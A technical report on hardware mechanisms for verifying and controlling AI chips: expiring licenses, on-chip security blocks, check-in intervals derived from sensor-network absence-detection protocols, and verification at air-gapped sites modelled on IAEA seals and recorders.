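The nonces are 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

The blocks take up very little space. Most of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates in a compact published design. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows just under 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

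The messages may be more of a burden. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks must send 160 kilobytes for each renewal. (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with several hundred blocks.) For a site with 10,000 such chips, the authorizer would have to produce 100 million signatures per renewal. A few servers could handle that, but operators may worry that the messages could leak secrets, because a security officer can't tell a random nonce from encrypted data by looking at it.

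Unlike a check-in, this lock doesn't depend on keeping a secret inside the chip. Each security block holds only a public key, and the secret keys stay with the authorizer.

Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, in case one kind has a flaw. One kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy, and each license must include the 50 bits that the nonce specifies. About 100 licenses over five years would expose at most half of the secret. For a typical new nonce, an eavesdropper who had recorded all of those licenses would know 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block imposes a one-second delay on each attempt, trying them all takes about a year.

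The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats stopping a state that openly attacks the chips it holds as a more ambitious goal, partly because that state may have helped to design or manufacture them. Outsiders would have to examine the design and the factory before trusting the blocks. A flaw in the blocks could also stop chips whose owners had valid permission.

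### Why permission should lapse

A simpler off-switch would let the chip run until someone sent it a signal to stop. Petrie rejects this because no one can reliably send a signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection. A thief could defeat the switch by unplugging a cable.

Both of Petrie's designs work like a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of it. The chip stops unless someone keeps giving it permission to run, so a thief who disconnects it also prevents it from getting its next license. As with any fail-closed system, honest operators' chips also stop if the authorizer's service fails or the authorizer loses its signing keys. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to leave time for repairs.

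### What companies and researchers have built

Neither of Petrie's designs has been built. The 2025 paper relies on published sizes for similar circuits and an analysis of possible attacks. As of early December 2026, no chipmaker appeared to have announced an AI chip with this kind of expiring license or published a prototype.

The most similar commercial system is probably Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use. Customers buy licenses that unlock certain functions on Intel chips. This shows that a manufacturer can sell hardware whose functions depend on a license, but a customer trying to avoid a fee is a much weaker opponent than a smuggling ring or a state.

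The closest working prototype approves individual computing jobs rather than enforcing a license that expires. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate in front of a small AI accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. A separate board approves, numbers and encrypts each job. The gate checks the whole job before passing any of it on, and accepts it only if its number is higher than the last job's. In a test with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

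The prototype is good evidence that hardware can refuse unapproved work with little delay. El-Hadedy designed it to stop faulty or hostile software, and left physical attacks out of scope. A reset erases the gate's key and its memory of past jobs, so the design relies on someone trustworthy controlling the reset. But whoever holds a stolen chip controls both its reset and its power. Petrie's security blocks handle this case better in theory, because a reset leaves them with an allowance of zero.

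US policies now under way favor monitoring. The safeguards Nvidia announced in November, as CBS News reported them, also limit the types and quantities of chips it exports, but they include no expiring license. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists export certificates, periodic location checks and software authentication among the mechanisms that the Chip Security Act might require.

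### What happens when the power goes off

In both designs, a chip loses its unused running allowance when it loses power. Petrie treats this mainly as a nuisance for owners in the firmware design, since saving the unused allowance safely would take extra protected memory. The loss is useful to a verifier because a thief normally has to unplug a chip to remove it from its rack.

With security blocks, the stolen chip then does nothing until somebody sends its new nonces to the authorizer. The thief can keep the chip silent, which makes it useless, or request a license and risk discovery. This helps the authorizer most if it requires a signed identity and a location check before licensing any chip that has just restarted. If it signs any nonces it receives, the thief can send them through a company with a good record.

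The firmware design does not force this choice on a thief who has also taken unused licenses. The chip loses the rest of its current license but starts up again using the next one in its memory. A thief who steals a chip with three unused licenses of the example size gets about 20 days of work from it without contacting anyone.

A captor who seizes a whole site with the power on avoids this problem and keeps every running allowance. With the example license, that would be up to 6.8 days, and about half that on average if the chips renew at different times. He also has a strong reason to keep the power on, because losing it would empty all the allowances at once. Someone outside could cut the supply, but large data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running through outages.

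Ending a license whenever a chip loses power also affects honest operators. When a technician restarts a server to update it, each chip loses the rest of its license, and after a power failure a whole site needs new licenses before it can resume work. O'Gara and colleagues describe counters that would preserve the license when the power goes off. The chip would save its count about once an hour, and a small store of electricity would let it save the latest value as the power failed. However, a stolen chip would also keep the rest of its license when it was moved.

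The authorizer would see a burst of requests after a power failure at a site protected by security blocks. It would see the same burst if someone had trucked all the chips elsewhere and plugged them in. It could tell the two apart only with a location check or a visit.

### Saving licenses for later

An owner who expects to lose access may try to stockpile licenses. The firmware design makes this easy because each license is a file that remains valid until the chip uses it. Suppose the regulator issues 13 of the example licenses at a time to reduce paperwork. If it then discovers a violation and stops issuing them, the owner can still run the chips for up to 88 days.

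Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to issue more licenses only after the owner proves, with an attestation from each chip, that the chip has used its earlier ones. If the regulator allows only one unused license per chip, the owner can run a chip without new licenses for just under two weeks at most, using the current license and the spare. This rule also turns licensing into a slow check-in system, since the regulator gets a signed message from every chip the owner wants to keep running.

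Security blocks make it much harder to stockpile licenses, because each license works with only one nonce and the block generates a new nonce every time it starts. An unused license therefore becomes invalid after the next power cut. An owner can still build up a reserve on a running chip by requesting one license after another, as each adds to the allowance. To prevent this, the authorizer has to keep count of the licenses it signs and refuse to sign more than the chip could plausibly use. Any reserve that does build up is lost when the chip loses power.

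One of Petrie's variants would weaken this protection. In it, each block builds its nonce from its own ID and a count of the licenses it has used, to avoid relying on random numbers. An owner can predict the next few nonces and try to get licenses for them signed in advance, and those licenses would still work after a power cut. If the chip also contains blocks with random nonces, the saved licenses wouldn't be enough, because those blocks would stay locked.

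Random nonces make it harder to tell which chip a license is for. The firmware design puts the chip's ID in every license, so a regulator who learns that a particular chip is missing can refuse to license it. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip, so an operator with 1,000 registered chips, 50 of them broken, could request licenses for all 1,000 and use the 50 spare licenses on smuggled chips. The authorizer would still control how many chips could run, but not which ones. To control which ones, it would need each chip to sign its nonces with a device key, and the scheme would again depend on a secret that a thief might extract.

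### What a missing renewal means

If the lock works, a chip that hasn't renewed its license can do no more than its leftover allowance permits, so a verifier can wait longer before responding than it could with a heartbeat alone. But the verifier still doesn't know whether the chip is idle, broken or gone, or whether somebody is trying to break the lock.

A license metered by work has no due date, so the verifier can't tell when a renewal is late. For example, suppose a license counts operations and lasts a week at full load. A chip that customers use a quarter of the time needs a new license every four weeks, and an idle chip may not need one for a year.

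| What the license counts | When it runs out | What a missing renewal might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | After a fixed amount of work | The chip is idle, lightly used, switched off, broken or gone |
| Clock cycles | After a roughly fixed running time, longer if the operator slows the chip | The chip is running slowly, switched off, broken or gone |
| Time since power-on | After a fixed time with the power on | The chip is switched off, broken or gone |
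| Calendar time | On a date the authorizer knows in advance | The chip is broken or gone, or its owner chose not to renew |

Licenses that expire on a set date give the verifier the clearest signal, because an idle chip's license runs out on the same day as a busy chip's. An expiry date also limits stockpiling, since saved licenses expire too. But an owner might not bother to renew the license for a spare chip, so a missing renewal would be suspicious only if the rules required owners to renew every enrolled chip, including those in storage, or to declare in advance that they won't.

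To enforce an expiry date, the chip needs a clock that its owner can't set back. The clock has to keep running while the chip is in storage or transit, so it needs a battery inside a protected enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues also want it to correct for temperature and resist attempts to slow it down through its surroundings or power supply. A quartz clock that drifts by a few minutes a year is accurate enough for weekly licenses. It is harder to decide what the chip should do when the battery dies. If the chip locks itself, an honest owner may lose an expensive processor because a cheap part failed. If it keeps working, a thief has a reason to drain the battery.

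A designer could avoid the battery by combining security blocks with a timer that measures how long the power has been on. The chip's allowance falls to zero when it loses power, so the timer never has to run while the chip is off. A chip left on would have to renew on schedule even if it had no work, though a chip stored without power would still send no renewal requests. Petrie's 2025 design counts operations instead, which suits his purpose of stopping unauthorized use but makes the renewals less informative.

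*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a license with both a budget and an expiry date, which the chip enforces without contacting anyone. The budget would limit how much work the chip could do, as a treaty might require, and the verifier would know from the date when to expect a request. Such a license would still need the trusted clock.

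Shorter licenses require more frequent renewals, so the verifier learns sooner when a chip has stopped requesting them. They also make more work for operators and give honest ones more chances to miss a renewal. A thief can try to break the license lock without the verifier knowing, both between renewals and after the license expires. When a stolen chip misses a renewal, the verifier therefore has limited time to act, because the chip stays disabled only until the thief breaks the lock.

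## Setting the check-in interval against the time tampering takes

A thief who wants to copy a chip's device key or break its license lock usually has to switch the chip off and open its package. The chip can't respond to the verifier's nonces during this work. If the check-in interval is shorter than the minimum time the work takes, the chip will miss a check-in before the thief finishes.

Engineers call this absence detection. They developed it for cheap networked devices such as field sensors and factory controllers, so applying it to AI chips is an extrapolation. The attacker in their papers is usually a stranger who has to reach a device without its owner noticing, whereas an AI chip's attacker may be the operator, who owns the building where the chip is kept.

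### From captured sensors to DARPA

A wireless sensor network may consist of hundreds of small, unguarded devices spread over open ground. Most security protocols for these networks assumed that an attacker could pick up a device and take full control of it, but nobody knew how much work that took. *Tampering with Motes* (Becher, Benenson and Dornseif, 2006) addressed this question by evaluating physical attacks on sensor hardware. Later researchers cite it for the assumption that an attacker must take a device offline before tampering with it.

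In *Emergent properties* (2008), Conti, Di Pietro and colleagues describe a network of mobile devices that keep track of when they meet. If one device fails to reappear within a set time, the others flag it as captured. When neighboring devices also shared what they knew, the network detected a capture in under 2,000 seconds, compared with about 9,000 for the benchmark method.

This method finds missing devices but not infected ones. *DARPA* (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks, by Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) combined absence detection with a check of each device's software. At fixed intervals, every device broadcasts a signed and timestamped heartbeat. Its neighbors check the heartbeat, log it and pass it on, until every device has a record of every other. The network's owner collects the logs from time to time and looks for gaps.

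An attacker who has extracted a device's key can forge its heartbeats from then on. But he can't insert the heartbeat the device missed while he was tampering with it, because the other devices have already logged its absence. The log of any one device he hasn't captured is enough to reveal the gap.

The interval between heartbeats therefore has to be shorter than the time a capture takes, with a small margin for clock errors and slow messages:

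interval < *t* − 2 × largest clock difference − longest network delay

If tampering takes 48 hours, clocks differ by up to a minute, and a message takes up to a minute to arrive, the check-in interval can be anything under 47 hours and 57 minutes.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that an attacker could infect the remaining devices with malware that changes their clocks, so that they accept a late heartbeat as on time. Each device therefore needs a clock that no software can change. A verifier of AI chips can avoid the problem by sending the nonces itself and timing the answers on its own clock.

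DARPA's main drawback is the number of messages. With *n* devices, each must receive *n* − 1 heartbeats per round, or nearly a million deliveries in total for 1,000 devices and nearly 100 million for 10,000. It also raises false alarms easily, because one lost heartbeat leaves a gap in the logs. In the efficient version, the owner learns only that some device was absent, not which one.

### How SCAP passes a secret along

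A year later, *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) replaced the logs with a shared secret that changes every period. To get the next secret, a device has to know the previous one. The paper calls its protocol SCAP and the secret a "heartbeat", but "period secret" is clearer, since a device receives it rather than sends it.

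Before deployment, the owner stores the first two period secrets in a protected part of every device. Each device also gets a device key that only it and the owner know, and a key pair with which it can set up a private channel to each neighbor. One device acts as the leader. In every period, the following happens:

1. When its clock reaches the new period, the leader starts using the secret it had stored as "next" and generates a new random one to follow it. It tells its neighbors that a new secret is available.
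2. Each neighbor checks its own clock, makes the same switch and sends a short request. It encrypts the request with a key that combines the current period secret and the private channel key.
3. If the leader can decrypt the request, the neighbor must know the current secret. The leader then sends the new one, encrypted with the same combined key.
4. The neighbor stores the new secret and offers it to its own neighbors, which request it in the same way.
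5. A device that is away for the whole period doesn't receive the new secret. In the next period it can't produce a readable request, so no other device gives it any later secret either.

The combined key protects against an attacker who has only a channel key or only a current period secret. By the time someone takes a device apart and gets its channel keys, the period secrets inside have expired. An attacker who obtains a current secret elsewhere still can't read the traffic between two devices without their channel key.

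To check the network, the owner sends a timestamped request to one device, which passes it on. Every device encrypts the timestamp with its device key, and the devices merge the answers on the way back. All of this traffic uses the period secret, so a device that has missed a period secret can't contribute, and the owner sees that that device's answer is missing.

### Why the period can be at most half of *t*

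In DARPA, the check-in interval could be almost as long as *t*, the time tampering takes. SCAP allows only half of that, because each device stores a secret that will still be valid in the next period.

The worst case is a capture at the very start of a period, just after the device has received its next secret. The device now holds one secret for the current period and one for the following period. If the attacker finishes before the end of the following period, he can use the second secret to request a third, and the device will be back in the group without having missed anything. The tampering therefore has to take longer than both periods together:

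2 × period ≤ *t*, so period ≤ *t* ÷ 2

Suppose tampering takes 48 hours and the check-in period is 24 hours. An attacker who takes a chip at the end of Monday, right after it has received Tuesday's secret, gets it open at the end of Wednesday, when Tuesday's and Wednesday's secrets have both expired. If the period were 30 hours, the second secret would be valid until hour 60, and the attacker would have 12 hours to obtain the third. Slow messages and inexact clocks reduce the margin, so the verifier should set the period slightly below 24 hours.

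A plain check-in doesn't leave a secret in the chip for the next period. The same reasoning as for DARPA should then apply, but the verifier also has to count the grace period, because an attacker who extracts the key before it ends can answer late and look like an operator with a bad connection:

interval + grace period < *t*

If tampering takes 48 hours (*t*), daily check-ins with a 12-hour grace period leave 12 hours to spare, but a two-day grace period would let the attacker finish before it ran out. Checking in every *t*/2 is still a sensible choice for a plain scheme, since it leaves almost *t*/2 for the grace period.

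Existing tools and proposals check on chips rather infrequently compared with the time tampering takes. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence normally requests an attestation from a GPU once a day, so it could expose tampering only if the chip is offline for more than a day and someone follows up on the missed attestation. A license that must be renewed weekly could expose only an absence of more than a week.

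The hard part is estimating *t*. Ibrahim and colleagues say that attacks that open the package can take from several hours to weeks. The SCAP rule gives a check-in period of three hours for a *t* of six hours, and one week for a *t* of two weeks. The verifier has to base *t* on the fastest attack a capable opponent could manage. A state laboratory could practice on unenrolled chips of the same model until it had cut weeks of work to days, without the verifier seeing any sign of it. Tougher packaging increases *t*, which allows less frequent check-ins.

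### What the simulations measured

Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer implemented SCAP on a cheap microcontroller with an 80 MHz processor and a short-range radio. They measured how long encryption and transmissions took, then put those times into a network simulator.

In the first set of simulations, the devices formed a tree with the leader at the top, stayed still, and had no failed connections. The secret reached 500,000 devices in under 2.3 seconds when each device passed it to eight others, and in under 1.7 seconds when each passed it to two. A report naming every healthy device took much longer, more than 152 seconds for as many devices, because the list grows with the network.

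SCAP is fast mainly because each device needs only about three short messages per period, so the total grows in proportion to the number of devices, rather than to its square as in DARPA. For 10,000 devices, SCAP needs about 30,000 messages and DARPA needs on the order of 100 million. Extrapolating from DARPA's published results, Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer calculate that SCAP would be 3,800 times faster than DARPA with 500,000 devices.

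The second set was meant to be difficult. The devices moved at random through a square kilometer at 5 to 15 meters per second and had a radio range of 50 meters, so they constantly lost contact. In each five-minute period, the secret had 2.5 minutes to spread, and the devices then had another 2.5 minutes to elect a new leader if necessary. A five-minute period is short enough to detect attacks that take more than ten minutes.

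Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer then measured how long SCAP ran before it excluded a healthy device by mistake. The average was 2.4 days with 60 devices and about 65 days in a denser network of about 90, whose radios could together cover at most 43 percent of the area. Individual runs varied widely, so these averages don't reliably predict the time for any one network. Usually the mistake involved a single device that had moved away from the others and met none of them in time, and it had little effect on the rest.

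The averages look better when measured in renewals. At 12 periods an hour, 60 devices complete about 41,000 renewals in 2.4 days, and 90 devices complete about 1.7 million in 65 days. If 10,000 chips renewed once a day with the same error rates, the verifier would wrongly exclude a chip about every four days in the worse case and about every 170 days in the better one. These estimates show only the scale of the problem, because chips in a rack don't move out of radio range.

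The simulations also tested what happens when the leader fails. Any device that hasn't received the new secret on time generates its own and announces it with its ID number. Devices compare the ID numbers they receive, and the one with the lowest number becomes the new leader. Devices encrypt every election message with the current period secret, so a device that has already dropped out can't take part. With 60 moving devices, all working devices agreed within 150 seconds on average. In the denser network, recovery took less than 130 seconds.

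### When one state holds every chip

In SCAP, a trusted owner checks their devices for damage by outsiders. With AI chips, the party holding the devices is the suspect, so two of SCAP's features are no longer useful.

SCAP can reliably name the captured devices only if more than half of all devices are honest. The owner accepts an incomplete report if it includes at least half of the devices, and treats the missing ones as compromised. An attacker with the keys of more than half could therefore submit a report containing only those devices, and the owner would mistake the captured devices for healthy ones and the healthy ones for captured. SCAP can still detect that something is wrong if just one device is honest, but when a single state holds every chip, the verifier can't assume that even one is out of the attacker's reach.

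The other is how the chips elect a leader. If a state disconnected a whole data center, the chips inside would lose contact with the leader, elect a new one and keep renewing their secrets. They would continue to accept one another as healthy for as long as the state wanted.

For AI chips, the secrets would therefore have to come from a server that the operator doesn't control, such as the verifier's, and the operator must not control any backup server either.

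An outside source also makes the scheme simpler. The verifier can deal with each chip directly instead of relying on neighboring chips to pass secrets along. For 10,000 chips with daily renewals, that means about one exchange every nine seconds. The verifier can see which chip hasn't responded, so it doesn't need a majority to identify that chip. It can also give each chip its own secret, so that a leak from one doesn't help an attacker with the rest. With a shared secret, an attacker who leaked the current one from any running chip could use it to readmit other chips whose permanent keys he had already extracted.

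Some later protocols for small devices use an outside verifier in this way. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, surveyed 40 protocols for checking many devices at once and list eight that detect physical attacks by absence. These use heartbeats like DARPA, changing secrets like SCAP, software checks that come round more often than *t*, or a mixture. (The survey calls SCAP "SCAPI", the name under which Kohnhäuser, Büscher and colleagues (2017) published it at a conference.)

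*slimIoT* (2018) is probably the closest match for AI chips. Its verifier frequently checks every device's software, and each check also renews a secret. If a device misses a check, the verifier detects its absence and the device can't join the next round. Devices don't need to identify their neighbors or exchange keys with them, which would suit a data center where technicians regularly swap servers.

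Ahmadi and colleagues caution that the security of most protocols in their survey rests on informal arguments or proof sketches. SCAP's proof is also a sketch. Anyone adapting one of these protocols to chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each would want a more thorough analysis first.

### Repairs and short trips

Wired racks should cause fewer false alarms than roaming sensors, because their connections don't depend on who is nearby. But their false alarms may come in groups. Chips in a rack often share a switch and a power supply, so one fault can make dozens miss the same check-in.

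A chip sent back to the manufacturer for repair may also be silent for weeks, and SCAP would exclude it permanently. That may be acceptable for a cheap sensor, but the owner of an expensive processor will expect a way to have it readmitted, such as an inspection.

Some later protocols are more tolerant of missed check-ins. *PADS* (2018) notes that a healthy device may fail to answer because it is busy, has gone idle to save its battery or has moved out of range, so the protocol can list a device as unknown instead of compromised. As Ahmadi and colleagues describe the 2022 protocol HolA, when a device misses a software check, the others start sending it heartbeats and treat it as captured only if it stays absent for at least *t*.

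HolA's rule would be useful for AI chips. If a chip's last valid answer and its next one are less than *t* apart, nobody can have had time to open it, and the verifier could readmit it automatically. The verifier would need to inspect only chips that had been silent for *t* or longer, so most restarts and short network faults would not lead to an inspection, provided that the verifier's estimate of *t* was right.

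*Swarm-Net* (2024) handles lost messages differently. Each device's nonce changes after every round, but a gateway keeps a list of valid nonces so that it can resynchronize a device that has fallen behind. A verifier of AI chips could do the same with period secrets, but it would have to delete old secrets from the list before *t* had passed. Otherwise, an attacker could use one to resynchronize a chip he had opened.

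A check-in interval short enough to catch tampering may be too long to catch a move. An operator might need only three hours to move a chip to a nearby undeclared site and reconnect it, and the site would be too close for delay-based location checks to detect the change. If check-ins were daily, the operator could move the chip between two check-ins without missing either. To catch the move, the verifier would have to require check-ins less than three hours apart.

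A chip could instead keep its period secret in memory that is erased when it loses power. Unplugging the chip even briefly would then break the chain, much as it empties the running allowance in Petrie's security blocks. In both designs, honest operators who restart their servers could trigger the same loss.

### Tampering that needs no absence

Absence detection fails if the attacker can leave the chip running. In a side-channel attack, he calculates the key from measurements of the running chip, such as its power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. Ibrahim and colleagues say this may take only a few minutes, or up to a day when an insider does it on site. Their protocol doesn't cover these attacks, but they think the owner is very likely to notice one because the attacker has to place bulky equipment, such as an oscilloscope, next to the device.

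That is a fair assumption for an office building or a factory, but in a data center whose operator is the attacker, nobody would report an oscilloscope. The survey by Ahmadi and colleagues found that few protocols consider such attacks. The chip itself would have to provide the protection, for instance through shielded circuits or calculations that take the same steps whatever the key is. Cameras and unannounced visits could also make it riskier to set up the equipment.

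A bug in the protected firmware would be worse, because it might let an attacker read the key without touching the chip. DARPA and SCAP both assume that software attacks can't reach the protected keys.

An attacker may also be able to split the work into several short absences. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an attacker can probe a chip's internal wiring while it runs, but must first switch it off to remove the packaging and the layers underneath. If he could do that preparation in several sessions and return the chip to its rack in time for each check-in, the verifier would never see a long gap. *t* would then be the duration of the longest single step that needs the power off, which could be much shorter than the whole job. Before setting an interval, a verifier would need a laboratory to attack the same model of chip and time each of those steps.

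## Checking chips at air-gapped and secret sites

Regular check-ins don't work at a site where the chips can't send messages. Military and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive computers off outside networks because any connection could be used to break in or leak secrets. Some companies do the same to protect unreleased AI models or customer records. Encryption would hide the contents of the check-ins, but the messages would still reveal that the site exists, roughly how many chips it has and when they run. Under a treaty, the messages would also go to a rival state, whose intelligence service would want that information.

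A plain heartbeat system treats an air-gapped or secret site as permanently dark. If the site holds 5,000 enrolled chips, the verifier counts 5,000 missed check-ins every day, and it would count the same number if the operator had sold them all. The verifier could exempt the site, but then an operator could make chips disappear unnoticed by registering them there first.

The table lists the main alternatives, roughly from the least to the most intrusive. The delays assume a weekly courier and monthly visits.

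| Method | What crosses the fence | When the verifier learns that a chip is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-carried nonces and licenses | One storage device out, another one in | At the next courier run, up to a week later |
| Send-only link | Data going out all the time | Within hours |
| Sealed recorder | Inspectors who come to read it | At the next reading, up to a month later |
| Resident inspectors | Inspectors, every day | Within days, depending on how many chips they count |
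| Verified power-off | Inspectors, and perhaps signals from seals | When a seal reports an opening, or at the next visit |

### A weekly courier for 5,000 chips

Petrie suggests carrying nonces and licenses on storage devices as an emergency measure for when a network fails. An air-gapped site would have to do it routinely. Suppose the 5,000 chips contain his security blocks, each of which needs a license signed for its own nonce. A weekly run could go like this:

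1. On Monday morning, a technician collects the nonces from all the chips over the site's internal network and copies them to a storage device. Each chip signs its own batch, so the authorizer can tell which chips have asked.
2. A security officer checks the files and gives the device to a courier.
3. The authorizer compares the requests with its register and signs the licenses.
4. On Tuesday, the courier brings the licenses back on a new device. The security officer scans it for malware, and the technician loads the licenses into the chips.

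The licenses have to last at least a week, and in practice closer to two, because a late courier could otherwise stop the whole site.

Restarts are a bigger nuisance here than at a connected site because a security block loses its allowance when the power goes off. A chip that restarts on Wednesday sits idle until the following Tuesday unless someone makes an extra trip. The operator can schedule maintenance for early Monday, just before the technician collects the nonces, and lose only about a day. But a power failure can happen on any day, and a single one would stop all 5,000 chips.

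A hand-carried check-in also can't show where a chip is. Delay-based location checks depend on millisecond differences in reply time, and a hand-carried reply takes a day. An operator who had secretly moved the chips to another country could send the files back and forth over the internet and hand the courier a storage device with a valid reply at the gate. To rule this out, the verifier needs its own people or equipment inside the site.

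### Why random numbers worry security officers

Petrie expects worries about leaks through the nonces to be greatest at air-gapped data centers. Taking his estimate of about 10 kilobytes of nonces as the figure for one chip, the weekly total is

5,000 chips × 10 kB = 50,000 kB = 50 MB.

Fifty megabytes can hold about 25,000 pages of plain text. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes and would fit into two nonces. Stealing a large AI model this way would be much harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. At 50 megabytes per weekly delivery, moving that much data would take 20,000 deliveries, or more than 380 years.

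The security officer can't tell by looking whether the file holds random nonces or encrypted secrets. The designer could have hidden a circuit in the chip that copies keys from memory, encrypts them and outputs the result as nonces. The authorizer would sign these as usual and the chip would keep working, so nobody at the site would have reason to suspect it. A Chinese military site with American chips, or an American site with Chinese chips, would have to take this possibility seriously.

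One remedy is to send nothing random. In the firmware version of Petrie's scheme, the owner of air-gapped chips sends the regulator a list of their device IDs, by email if necessary, and gets licenses back. The list is the same every week unless the owner has added or removed chips, so an officer can easily check it. But the owner could keep sending the same list after selling the chips. To prevent this, the regulator would have to ask for signed attestations, but many kinds of signature also contain random-looking data. Designers could choose a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. A chip then could not hide anything in its signature, and the officer could confirm this by checking the signature with the chip's public key.

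Another remedy is to make the nonces predictable by using Petrie's variant that builds them from a block ID and a license count. The officer can then work out in advance what every block should send and stop the delivery if anything differs. This variant makes it easier to stockpile licenses, but the authorizer can limit that by refusing to sign for any count more than one step ahead.

A third approach would keep the nonces random but take control of them away from the chip. Each block would give its random number to the security officer's computer, which would add its own random number and run both through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint. Only the fingerprint would leave the site, and the license would have to match it. The block couldn't hide a message in the fingerprint because it wouldn't know the officer's number in advance. The operator couldn't force an old nonce to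 come up again because nobody can practically work backward from a fingerprint to the numbers that produce it. This approach seems the best of the three for a site that distrusts its chips and a verifier that distrusts the site. It would need a hash circuit in every block, which would make the blocks larger and harder to check for flaws.

Bringing license files into the site is also risky, because a storage device can carry malware. A careful site would probably accept only write-once discs and reject any file that isn't exactly the expected length.

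### A link that only sends

A data diode is a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction. One example is an optical fiber with a laser at the inner end and just a light sensor at the outer end. The chips could use it to report every hour, and no intruder could send anything back through it.

The verifier can't send anything either, including nonces, so each chip would have to sign the date and a running count instead. An operator who could set a chip's clock forward could have it sign a year of check-ins in an afternoon, sell the chip, and send the messages on schedule. The design therefore depends on a clock the operator can't change. The design also can't deliver licenses, so chips that need them would still need the courier.

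A send-only link would suit a power company or a bank that mainly fears intruders. It is less attractive to an intelligence agency, because it keeps attackers out but creates a permanent channel through which secrets could leak. The operator could reduce this risk by adding its own relay, which would check that every message had the agreed length and format and send it on at a fixed time. A chip could then no longer leak data by reporting slightly early or late, though it could still hide data in any part of the message that looked random.

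### A sealed recorder inside the site

The verifier could instead keep its own check-in server inside the site. This would be a small computer in a tamper-evident case, connected to the chips but not to the outside. Every hour it would send each chip a new nonce, check the answer, and log the result and the time. Inspectors would read the log when they visited.

Suppose an operator needs 48 hours to open a chip and extract its key. One chip stops responding at 2 a.m. on the 3rd of the month and responds again at 2 p.m. on the 5th. An inspector who reads the log on the 30th sees a 60-hour gap, so the verifier can no longer trust that chip's key. If a courier had instead collected responses only on the 1st and the 30th, the verifier would have missed the gap.

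The inspector still learns of the gap 25 days after the chip came back. If the operator had sold the chip on the 3rd, the buyer would have had it for 27 days before anyone outside knew. In a connected system, the check-in interval largely determines both how short an absence the verifier can detect and how soon it learns of one. With a recorder, the hourly check-ins determine how short an absence the verifier can detect, but the monthly visits determine when it learns of one, so it can reconstruct what happened in detail but usually too late to stop it.

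A recorder can also do location checks that a courier can't. If a chip replies within a tenth of a millisecond, it is at most 10 km away if the signal travels over ordinary fiber, or 15 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. This check would expose an operator who had moved the chips to another city and was relaying the nonces to them, but not one who had moved them to a nearby building.

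The obvious way for the operator to evade the checks is to break the recorder. A battery protects it against a power cut, and each log entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that nobody can remove an entry without leaving a trace. But neither measure helps if a fire destroys the recorder, and the verifier would then lose track of all 5,000 chips at once and have to count them again. Several recorders that track overlapping groups of chips would limit the loss.

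The site would have to let a rival's computer onto its internal network. To reassure the operator, the verifier could bring five identical recorders and let the operator choose one to install and four to take apart. The two sides would also have to agree on what the inspector may take away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training facility. If a similar rule applied to the recorder, the inspector would have to read the log on site and could take away only conclusions.

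### How the IAEA uses seals and cameras

Something similar already works in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and much of its equipment runs with no inspector present. Some electronic seals, for instance, send light through a loop of optical fiber that holds a lid or door shut, and record the time if anyone opens the loop. According to IAEA figures that Scher and colleagues quote, the agency collects data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place.

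The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) explains that some unattended systems transmit their data off the site and others don't. Those that don't are effectively sealed recorders. At the time of the guide, more than 280 systems did transmit, typically sending 20 to 25 megabytes once a day. Over a week, that is about three times the 50 megabytes of nonces in the courier example. So some states already let larger amounts of encrypted data leave their nuclear sites, but that data comes from the IAEA's own cameras and sensors, while nonces come from the chips that process the secrets.

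Under the guide, equipment that loses its connection stores its measurements and sends them when the connection returns, and the IAEA considers a backup line unnecessary. But each system also sends reports on its own condition, and if one doesn't arrive, the IAEA immediately asks the national authority to have someone reset the server or check the cables. A chip verifier could copy this rule by accepting late logs but asking at once about a recorder that has stopped reporting. At a fully air-gapped site, the recorder couldn't send even that short report unless the operator allowed a send-only link for the recorder alone.

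Inspectors have long wanted remote data, mainly to save on travel. *Ahaus Field Test Remote Data Transmission Phase II* (1998) says the most important requirement for remote monitoring is that authentic data reach IAEA headquarters without loss. Persson (2014) explains that inspectors wanted to detect missing plutonium within a month, which largely determined how often they had to visit plutonium stores, such as the one at Sellafield in England, to check seals and review camera footage. Electronic seals that report remotely can make many of those visits unnecessary. At Sellafield, inspectors also used group seals to minimize the knowledge they would lose if any one seal failed. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* attributes rapid growth in remote transmission to the reduced effort and cost of inspections.

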